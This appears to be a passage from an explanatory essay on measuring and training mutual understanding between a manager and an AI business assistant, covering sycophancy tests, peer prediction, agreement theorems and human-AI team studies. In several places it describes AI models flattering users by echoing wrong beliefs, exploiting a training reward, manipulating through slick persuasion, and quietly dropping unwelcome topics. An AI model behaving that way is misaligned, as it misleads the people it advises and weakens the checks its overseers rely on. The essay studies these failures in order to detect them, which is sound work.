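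Another repair requires the AI to give the same answer to a factual question whatever the user's opinion is. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes a study in which statements like "I believe the answer is X" led models to agree with wrong beliefs 63.7% of the time on average. The developer could use the earlier test with the manager and the head of operations and penalise any difference in what the assistant tells them about the cause. An assistant that always blames the price would pass this test, so the reward must also include accuracy.

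Strict invariance makes the assistant ignore the evidence in the manager's opinion. With the track record in the earlier example, the assistant should raise its estimate from 25% to 40% if she blames the price, and lower it to 10% if she doesn't. The developer should therefore penalise only a difference of more than 30 points between its estimates in the two cases. Assigning opinions at random and rewarding accuracy has the same problem. Opinions in that training data carry no information, so the assistant will learn to ignore them even when a real manager knows something.

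Outcomes can show who was right without relying on either side's judgment. But a company might see a dozen relevant outcomes a year, and training needs thousands. Past decisions can provide some of the rest if the assistant hasn't already seen how they turned out.

Finally, the company can keep one measure out of training as a check. If the reward keeps rising while the withheld score falls, the AI has probably learned to exploit the reward. But the company then can't train on what may be its best measure. The check also becomes less reliable with repeated use. A company that trains ten versions and keeps the one with the highest withheld score has optimised that score a little. A withheld test of explanations should use readers like the real managers, because Karvonen and colleagues' training produced explanations that helped weak predictors and misled strong ones.

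Of the five measures, improvement in the manager's accuracy on questions somebody else picked seems the best starting point. The company would also score the views she held before the talk.

### Training a collaborator to resist bad suggestions

*Learning "Partner-Aware" Collaborators in Multi-Party Collaboration* (Nath and Krishnaswamy, 2025) tried a form of invariance on AI agents whose partner gives both good and bad advice. In one task, the agent sees four cards marked U, S, 8 and 9 and has to test the rule that every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. It should turn over U and 9. Suppose it plans to turn over only U, and its partner suggests adding 8, which can't disprove the rule. An agent that gives in easily will turn over U and 8, while a better one will reject the suggestion and may notice that it needs 9.

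Their method, the *Interruptible Collaborative Roleplayer* (ICR), trains the agent to maximise

$$J = U - \lambda_1\,D(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \lambda_2\,D(\pi, \pi_{\text{cf}})$$

$U$ is the task score, and $\pi$ is the set of probabilities the agent gives its possible replies after a suggestion. $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The first penalty keeps the agent close to a reference model that imitates GPT-4o. For the second, the researchers add a note to the agent's prompt that the partner's suggestion will definitely not help, and $\pi_{\text{cf}}$ is the set of probabilities it then gives the same replies. This penalty therefore discourages replies that the agent would give only if it assumed the suggestion was useful.

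An agent that ignored its partner completely would avoid the second penalty, so only the task score rewards listening. In the card task, a weight $\lambda_2$ of 0.2 worked best. At 0.01, the agent was poor at telling good suggestions from bad, and at 1.0 it put consistency ahead of solving the task.

Nath and Krishnaswamy trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in several ways and ran 100 conversations per task, with GPT-4o making the suggestions. In the other task, agents use a balance scale to work out the weights of coloured blocks. The score for this task combines how many statements the agents settled on with how many were correct.

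| Training method | Blocks: score | Cards: accuracy | Cards: new kinds of solution considered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating GPT-4o | 5.97 | 0.71 | −0.13 |
| DPO (learning from preferred and rejected replies) | 9.56 | 0.82 | 2.80 |
| IPO (a variant of DPO) | 7.64 | 0.78 | 2.87 |
| PPO (reinforcement learning without the second penalty) | 7.37 | 0.81 | 2.94 |
| PSO-Intent (the agent is told that suggestions always help) | 8.09 | 0.76 | 2.73 |
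| ICR | 14.06 | 0.88 | 3.35 |

ICR also scored highest when agents could only choose from fixed moves instead of talking, with 10.87 on the blocks task against 7.81 for PPO, the runner-up. The researchers did not reward consensus during training in the main experiments. In preliminary experiments, rewarding it often made the agents' conclusions less accurate.

The experiments involved no people, and the suggestions always came from the same model. The researchers call the last column "common ground", but it counts the variety of solutions considered, and neither task requires an agent to say what its partner believes. The ICR results are therefore evidence about resisting bad advice more than about understanding. Nath's dissertation, *The Generative Friction Trilogy* (2026), says that ICR-trained agents outperform frontier models, whereas the original paper describes their performance as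 comparable to GPT-4o's.

### Scoring reports without known answers

Some reports can never be checked against an outcome. For example, the company may never learn why a particular subscriber left. Economists have designed scores that encourage honest reports even in such cases.

In *peer prediction*, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, an organiser scores each report by how well it predicts another person's report. Suppose two analysts read separate samples of exit interviews and report whether price or late deliveries seem to be the main reason people left. The organiser knows that the two reasons start out equally likely and that each sample points to the right one 80% of the time. If one sample points to deliveries, the other will too with probability $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 68\%$. The organiser therefore treats a report of "deliveries" as a 68% forecast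 that the other analyst will report deliveries, and a report of "price" as a 32% forecast.

An analyst whose sample points to deliveries can expect a Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.22 for saying so and 0.35 for saying "price". Answering honestly therefore gives the better expected score, provided the other analyst is honest too. But if both always say "deliveries" without reading anything, each gets a still better score of 0.10. A 2013 version by Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh rewards matches on the same question and subtracts matches between different questions, so a pair that always gives one answer gains nothing.

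Neither version stops an assistant that has read the manager's report from copying it. Peer prediction assumes that the two sides report privately and have separate evidence. The original version also assumes that the organiser knows how their evidence is related. Using a second copy of the assistant as the peer would violate the assumption of separate evidence, since two copies tend to make the same mistakes.

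The *Bayesian truth serum*, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004, asks each respondent for their own answer and for an estimate of how many others will give each answer. These resemble the own views and guesses in the colleague's record. An answer's score is

$$\ln\frac{\text{share of people who gave it}}{\text{typical prediction of that share}}$$

and respondents also earn points for accurate predictions. If 40% of managers blame late deliveries but the typical prediction was 25%, that answer scores 0.47. The majority answer, at 60% against a prediction of 75%, scores −0.22. Honesty pays because people reasonably treat their own view as evidence of what others think, and so expect it to be more common than others predict.

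The result holds only for a large group of respondents who share the same starting beliefs, update them by Bayes' rule and expect the others to be honest. Jens Witkowski and David Parkes later designed a version for yes-or-no questions that works with as few as three people, but one manager and one assistant are still too few. With enough managers, the company could use the method to encourage honest answers about matters it can't check, though a sincere mistake that many of them share could still score well.

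### Agreement that nobody rewards

In a second line of theory, agreement is a by-product of accuracy. In 1976 Robert Aumann proved that if two people start with the same beliefs and update by Bayes' rule, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge between them, those probabilities must be equal. John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis showed in 1982 that such people can reach agreement by taking turns announcing their probabilities, without stating their evidence.

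The reason agreement follows can be seen in a single step. Suppose the manager forecasts $p$, and the assistant hears this and answers with $p'$. Assume the assistant is *calibrated* given both numbers, meaning that whenever this pair of forecasts comes up, the event happens a share $p'$ of the time. With $o$ as the outcome and averages taken over many forecasts,

$$\text{average of }(p-o)^2 - \text{average of }(p'-o)^2 = \text{average of }(p'-p)^2$$

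A change of forecast therefore reduces the squared error by the square of the change. The error can't fall below zero, so if it starts at 0.25, the two sides can have at most 25 rounds in which the average squared change is 0.01, or a typical gap of 10 points. Large disagreements must eventually stop, even though neither side earns points for agreeing.

An assistant that copies the manager's forecasts meets the calibration condition only if her forecasts are already calibrated. If events she rates at 80% happen half the time, the assistant's forecasts are miscalibrated too. In 2024 Natalie Collina, Surbhi Goel, Varun Gupta and Aaron Roth built agreement protocols that use conditions of this kind in place of Aumann's stronger assumptions of shared starting beliefs and perfect Bayesian reasoning.

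The weaker conditions are still hard to meet. Both sides have to be calibrated in how they respond to each other, and checking this takes many forecasts with known outcomes. People often don't respond that way. The forecasters in the AI-risk collaboration, for example, barely changed their forecasts in eight weeks. The two sides can also agree too early. Suppose cancellations will fall if exactly one of two rivals raises its price, and not otherwise, and each rival has an independent 50% chance of raising it. The manager knows one rival's plans and the assistant knows the other's. Both forecast 50% and agree at once, although together they know the answer. They would find it only by telling each other what they know.

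### When changing someone's mind is help

An assistant that is right about the courier should change the manager's mind, so a reward can't penalize all influence and needs a standard for which influence is acceptable. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) takes its standard from deliberative polls. In these polls, a random sample of citizens give their views, read balanced briefing materials, discuss the issues in small groups, question competing experts and then give their views again. People who disagree about a policy may still accept this as a fair way to change minds about it.

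The researchers recruited 4,088 Americans and had each talk to one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Three quarters discussed policy proposals, 65 in all, that earlier deliberative polls had covered. The rest talked about travel. About 44% of those who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. Across the proposals, average opinion tended to shift in the same direction as it had in the polls, while the travel group showed no such pattern.

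The polls had narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans, but the conversations with AI didn't. Hewitt and colleagues suggest sycophancy may be the reason, since a chatbot may challenge people less than political opponents do, but they didn't test this. The six models had similar effects on opinion even though people rated them quite differently, which is another reason to doubt that ratings show how much a model influences people.

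An AI can match the average result of a fair process without using a fair process itself. Hewitt and colleagues say so, and they don't propose the benchmark as a training target. Training on it would reward a model for pushing people in the direction of the poll by any method that worked. It could also penalize a model for giving people good information that the poll's participants never had.

The company can test the method of persuasion more directly. It takes the two versions of its data from the pressure test, which have different true causes, and tells the assistant to argue in both that late deliveries are the cause. The managers are volunteers who learn the truth afterwards. Suppose an argument that lays out all the figures persuades 3 managers in 10 when it is right and 1 in 10 when it is wrong, while a slick pitch persuades 9 in 10 when it is right and 8 in 10 when it is wrong. The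 pitch changes more minds, but its success hardly depends on the evidence, which is a good reason to call it manipulation. The company can then show the managers what the pitch left out and count how many return to their earlier view.

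## Checking that a measure works

A company that wants to use one of these scores to choose or train an assistant should test the score first. It can start with quick checks using scripted partners, then find out how many items the score needs to give a stable result. Next, it can run slower tests of whether pairs with high scores make better decisions, and whether decisions improve when understanding does.

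### Scripted partners

The colleague sets up five partners and knows in advance how well each one understands the manager:

- The mirror repeats whatever she says and guesses at random about anything she hasn't mentioned.
- The projector assumes that she shares all of the assistant's own views.
- The objector expects her to hold the opposite of those views, and sends everybody the same empty critique.
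- The generalist is the typical-person baseline, which knows nothing about her in particular.
- The informed partner has the reasons she wrote down before the talk, but not her answers to the held-out items.

The projector and the objector don't need an AI, because the colleague can work out their guesses from the record. For a questionnaire, an AI plays each part in a real conversation, and the managers learn about it afterwards.

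The table shows roughly what to expect from three of the measures. The prediction score averages accuracy on agreed items and accuracy on disagreement items, which are sorted using the views the assistant recorded before the talk. The criticism score uses ten faulty and ten sound accounts, and equals the share of planted faults that the partner correctly names minus the false-alarm rate.

| Scripted partner | Predicting her held-out answers | Criticising accounts | Her rating (1 to 7) |
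|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror | 50% | 0 | 6 |
| Projector | 50% | −0.1 | 5 |
| Objector | 50% | −1 | 2 |
| Generalist | 69% | −0.8 | 4 |
| Informed partner | 85% | 0.9 | 5 |

A measure works only if the informed partner scores clearly higher than the other partners. The informed partner does so on the first two measures, but the mirror gets the highest rating, so the rating fails as a measure of understanding. If the informed partner doesn't score highest on predictions, the person's answers may not depend on the reasons she gave, or the items may be so easy that the generalist gets them right too. If the mirror scores well above 50%, some held-out items probably came up in the conversation.

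For the criticism column, the colleague also tells the informed partner which faults are in which accounts, because a critic could know exactly why the manager blames the price without knowing that her figures are wrong. The generalist accuses everyone of the most common fault, which is in two of the ten faulty accounts, so it scores 0.2 − 1.

The projector flags an account whenever the author's conclusion differs from its own, so it can score well on the test without reading anyone's reasoning. Suppose the faulty figures lead eight of ten managers to the wrong cause, and the assistant already has the right one. The projector then flags eight of the ten faulty accounts and perhaps one sound one. It would score 0.7 if the test counted only flags. Requiring it to name the fault removes that score, and the colleague should also plant some faults in arguments that happen to reach the right conclusion.

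A win is clearer when the test has more items. With sixty items, 18 of them disagreements, the 16-point gap between the informed partner and the generalist has a standard error of about 8 points, if their mistakes are unrelated. With ten items, the standard error is about 21 points, and the generalist would score higher roughly one time in five.

The colleague should run the same check on guesses about the assistant. One imaginary manager submits her own views as her guesses, and another submits the opposite of her own views. The last two partners need to be real people, one who has the company's data but has never used the assistant, and one who has also read the assistant's reasons.

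### Repeatability and sample size

Even when both sides give steady answers, the score may change with the choice of items. To see how much, the colleague splits each manager's items at random into two halves with the same mix of agreements and disagreements, scores each half, and correlates the two scores across managers. If the correlation between halves is $r$, the reliability of the full set is about

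$$\frac{2r}{1+r}$$

A correlation of 0.4 gives 0.57. Doubling the number of items would raise that to about 0.73.

Next, the colleague has to decide how many items it takes to tell understanding from guessing. Suppose the assistant really gets 67% of disagreement items right, and the colleague wants a test that a coin-flipper passes only 5% of the time and this assistant passes 80% of the time. The number of items needed is

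$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5} + 0.842\sqrt{0.67 \times 0.33}}{0.67 - 0.5}\right)^2 \approx 52$$

where 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on a bell curve that correspond to 5% and 80%. If only 30% of items turn out to be disagreements, the colleague must write about 173 items to get 52.

Comparing two assistants takes far more items. To tell one that gets 67% right from one that gets 75% right, with the same error rates for the test, the colleague needs about 395 disagreement items for each. An assistant also needs to beat the typical-person baseline, not just chance, because that baseline may get two thirds of the disagreements right too.

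All these figures assume that the items are independent, and items from one person are not. A single belief lies behind many of the manager's answers. An assistant that grasps that she trusts complaints more than delivery records may get five items right for that one reason, and an assistant that has missed it may get all five wrong. Some managers are also easier to read than others. If $m$ is the number of disagreement items per manager and $\rho$ is the correlation between results on two items from the same manager, the colleague needs more items by a factor of

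$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

With three disagreements per manager and $\rho = 0.2$, the factor is 1.4, so the company needs 73 disagreement items from about 25 managers instead of 52 from 18. If all 52 came from one manager, they would count as fewer than five independent items of evidence about managers in general. They could still show that the assistant understands that manager, if they are based on many different beliefs.

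When each person answers many questions, it is easy to overlook that their answers are not independent. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023), people answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions and estimated their own score on each set, along with the score of an AI or another person. People who got no feedback expected the AI to beat them by 3.0 questions out of 12 on average, and another person to beat them by 0.8. That comparison uses 1,072 estimates from only 67 people. If half of the variation came from lasting differences between people, those estimates would provide about as much information as 126 independent ones. The gap between 3.0 and 0.8 is wide enough that it would probably remain after correcting for this.

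### Whether the score predicts better decisions

A repeatable score could still measure something that makes no difference to the company. To check for this, the colleague gives managers and the assistant twenty past decisions that weren't in the understanding test and whose right answers are now known. The manager and the assistant each decide alone, and then the manager sees the assistant's advice and makes a final choice. Puzzles that split the facts between the manager and the assistant could replace the past decisions.

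*From Accuracy to Readiness* (Lee, 2026) collects proposed ways of scoring such decisions but reports no experiment. Suppose that in 20 cases, the manager and the assistant both start out right in nine, only the manager in two, only the assistant in five, and neither in four. The manager alone gets 11 right and the assistant alone 14. Someone who always picked the better of the two answers would get 16. If the manager's final choices are right in 15 cases, the pair gets one more right than the assistant alone and one fewer than the possible 16, a shortfall Lee calls regret.

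Lee also looks at how the manager uses the advice. Suppose she accepts 13 of the assistant's 14 right answers and 3 of its 6 wrong ones. Her acceptance rate is 93% when it is right and 50% when it is wrong, and the difference of 43 points measures how well she tells the two apart. A manager who accepted everything would have a difference of zero. Counting how often she gives up a right answer for a wrong one is also useful. Lee cites repeated findings that stated trust is a poor guide to what people do with advice, so asking managers how much they trust the assistant can't replace these measures.

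The time she spends checking the assistant's work should fall too, but only when the assistant is right. An assistant that mirrors her views might also cut checking time a lot, because people seldom check an opinion that matches their own. So the colleague should record checking time separately for cases where the assistant was right and where it was wrong.

Clever managers may both understand the assistant better and make better decisions, so a correlation between the two would be weak evidence that the measure works. The colleague can fit a regression that predicts the number of right decisions from the understanding score, how well the manager and the assistant each do alone, and how often they agree. If the measure is useful, the understanding score should still predict right decisions after the regression accounts for the other three. Detecting even a simple correlation of 0.3 takes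 about 68 managers at the same error rates as before, so the colleague will probably need to pool data from several companies.

### Similar models and accurate ones in human teams

Management researchers have studied whether teams do better when their members understand one another. Huber and Lewis (2010) named this mutual understanding in *Cross-understanding*. In their definition, cross-understanding is built up from each member's understanding of every other member's mental model, which covers what the others know, what they think causes what, which issues they are sensitive to, and what they prefer.

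The largest study here, *Getting to know you* (Janardhanan, Lewis and colleagues, 2019), followed 859 people in 160 teams through a semester-long business simulation. Teams whose members were keener to learn developed more cross-understanding and later performed better, both as teams and individually. The effect was weaker when members were also keen to prove themselves or to avoid mistakes. In *Being open matters* (Meslec and Graff, 2015), a study of 156 people in 37 student teams, cross-understanding helped explain why teams open to different ways of thinking performed better.

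Neither study raised cross-understanding in randomly chosen teams, so other factors could explain the results. For example, people who want to learn would probably do better in a business simulation regardless of cross-understanding. The samples are also smaller than the number of participants suggests, because each team provides only one performance result.

The online appendix to *Getting to know you* points out that cross-understanding, unlike a shared mental model, doesn't need the members' models to be similar or even to overlap. In human teams, it is hard to tell whether similarity or understanding matters more to performance, because like-minded members can describe one another's views well just by projecting their own. If such a team performs better, a researcher who looks only at the raw accuracy of those descriptions might credit understanding for an improvement that came from similarity.

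To tell understanding apart from agreement, researchers would have to score understanding on items where the two parties disagree and include the agreement rate in the same analysis. The cross-understanding results are good evidence that knowing how colleagues think is associated with better performance. They don't show that thinking alike is useless, and it may well help in tasks that need fast, coordinated action without discussion.

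Studies of people working with machines have often used weaker measures. Srivastava and colleagues describe a study by Hanna and Richards in which people who had better shared mental models with a virtual agent trusted it more, and trust was linked to commitment, which was linked to performance. But the participants themselves rated the quality of the shared models, so the result may partly show that people who liked the agent rated it highly on everything.

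### Results with AI partners

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) has been the usual reference on whether people and AI work well together. It pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone.

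The results behind this average differed greatly depending on which partner was stronger. Pairs did better than the person alone by 0.46 standard deviations when the person was stronger, but worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was stronger. In one set of experiments, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time and an AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. At spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI again got 73%, but people got only 55%, and together they got 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI. They didn't measure this second ability, which would be a form of understanding.

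Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. For *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents find and read new studies of generative AI, which yielded 1,955 results from 420 papers. Many results shared an experiment with others, so the analysis allows for their dependence, as the colleague must with items from one manager. The pattern was much the same as in the earlier analysis. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but in the 171 results that also tested the AI alone, the pair did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. Pairs did better when they divided the work. Gains over people alone were larger when the AI gave explanations, which the earlier analysis had not found. These comparisons between studies can't establish causes, and people checked the AI agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage.

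The shortfall may be slightly exaggerated, because the better of two measured averages tends to be too high by chance. If the two sides were equally good and each average came from 50 independent observations, the better one would be too high by about 0.08 standard deviations. This bias can't account for most of a gap of 0.35, and it disappears when one side is much stronger.

*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) raises another possibility, that the disappointing results partly reflect the design of the experiments. People learn which sources to rely on when they find out the right answer after each case, and many experiments may give them too little chance to do so. In the trivia study, people who got feedback adjusted their view of the other player quickly over the first four to six sets of questions and slowly after that. Even after 16 sets, they rated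 the more accurate AI about 0.6 questions higher than they rated people with matched scores. The colleague should therefore let managers practise with feedback before testing whether understanding improves their decisions.

*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2025) provides the most direct link between understanding and results. It analysed how 667 people solved reasoning problems with and without AI, using a statistical model that estimates each person's ability to work alone separately from their ability to work with AI. People who were better at inferring and adapting to another's perspective did better with the AI, but no better alone. Each person's perspective-taking also varied from moment to moment, and the quality of the AI's replies varied with it, so differences in ability between people don't fully explain the link.

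Riedl and Weidmann report that, compared with working alone, people performed 29 percentage points better with GPT-4o and 23 points better with the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. Working alone is the easier comparison, but *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) points out that people also improved on problems the AI couldn't solve by itself, so they can't just have been copying its answers. It also reports that someone with no perspective-taking would get no benefit from the AI, though the estimate of −0.07 has an interval from −0.84 to 0.70, which leaves room for a sizeable benefit or a sizeable harm.

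Perspective-taking is a general skill, and a manager who is good at it could still be wrong about what her own assistant thinks. To connect the skill with understanding in the sense used here, researchers would need to have the same people both work with the AI and predict its answers.

### When different models help

Some researchers would object to any measure that draws the manager and the assistant closer together, because a pair with different models of the business can catch each other's mistakes. Suppose each is right about 70% of yes-or-no questions. Both are wrong 9% of the time if their mistakes are unrelated, but 30% of the time if they think exactly alike, and then their agreement gives them no reason to check again. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that an AI may add little independent information when it and its human partner rely on the same literature, data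 and assumptions. The manager and the assistant are in a similar position because they share a spreadsheet.

This is a strong argument against rewarding agreement, but difference alone doesn't make an individual decision more accurate. If the person and the AI are each right 70% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, both are right 49% of the time and only one is right 42% of the time. If they settle those splits with a coin toss, they are right 49% + 21% = 70% of the time, the same as either alone. If they pick the right side in 80% of splits, they reach about 83%. If the more forceful side usually wins and they pick the right side in only 40% of splits, they fall to about 66%, which is worse than if they had always given the same answer.

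Differing models are useful when the person and the AI can tell whose view to follow in a given case, and understanding each other should help them do that. A manager who knows that the assistant has never seen the customer complaints can discount its opinion on what people complain about and still trust it on delivery times.

*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* describes an experiment with groups of ten AI agents that gives some support to this reply. Each agent chose a number, and the numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents couldn't see one another's choices and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. In some groups the agents had different personas, and in others they had personas and were also told to think about what the other agents might do. The combination of common direction and distinct roles predicted success,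 but neither did alone. The task is very different from a business decision, although the paper cites similar findings for human groups.

The colleague can look for the same pattern among managers by adding a term to the regression, the understanding score multiplied by the disagreement rate. If the reply is right, understanding should help most in pairs that disagree often.

Understanding could also reduce the differences that make it useful. Janardhanan and colleagues say cross-understanding benefits teams partly by helping them avoid conversations that would set off disagreements. That may help a team that has to meet every day. But an assistant that has learned how much the manager dislikes hearing about the courier might stop raising the subject, and it would still predict her views just as accurately. The company should record both sides' own views again every few months. If disagreements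 become rarer while decisions get no better, the pair is probably losing a source of correction.

### Changing understanding by experiment

The surest test is to raise understanding in some randomly chosen pairs and see whether their decisions improve. One attempt, by Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) in *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, gave discouraging results. They tested, in conversations, four methods that make AI models better at story questions about what a character believes. Two of the methods change the prompt and two retrain the model. The researchers applied all four to Llama-3.1-8B and three to GPT-4o, both old models by now.

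On tasks with a definite goal, such as mathematics, coding and editing documents, no method significantly improved results, and one lowered Llama's physics score by 6.6 points. In conversations about emotional problems, the best methods raised GPT-4o's overall score for support quality from about 7.4 to 7.6, while retraining lowered Llama's ethics scores. A hundred people who ranked the versions during their own conversations showed no significant preference.

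Understanding the user may still help. The methods improved answers about characters in stories, but Gong and colleagues didn't separately test whether the models had become better at predicting the people they were talking to, who were simulated in the goal-oriented tasks. If the models didn't understand those users any better, there was no reason to expect the results to change. An experiment of this kind needs a measure of understanding that has passed the earlier tests. It should be used once, to confirm that understanding improved, and kept separate from the measure of success.

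To check its measure of how well managers understand the assistant, the company could randomly divide them into two groups. One group studies the assistant's reasons and its answers to a dozen altered cases. The other spends as long on the same company figures, with no mention of the assistant, so any advantage the first group has can't come from the facts alone. Both groups then make the twenty decisions with the assistant's help. A design used in *When Models Know More Than They Can Explain* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025) would add a further check. Its 118 participants worked out a strategy with an AI and then had to carry it out alone, which separates what people understood from what the AI did for them.

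In the 2026 meta-analysis, access to an AI improved results by about half a standard deviation, so the extra benefit of understanding the AI is probably smaller. To detect an improvement of a quarter of a standard deviation, the company would need about 200 managers in each group. A developer with many business customers could run a study that large, but a single firm couldn't.

The experiment is easier to set up on the assistant's side. In half of the conversations, chosen at random, the assistant receives the reasons its own manager wrote down. In the other half, it receives another manager's reasons, in the same format and at the same length. If the understanding score rises with the right reasons but decisions don't improve, the assistant's understanding of its manager wasn't what limited the pair's decisions. If decisions improve equally with another manager's reasons, the benefit came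 from reading more about how managers think.
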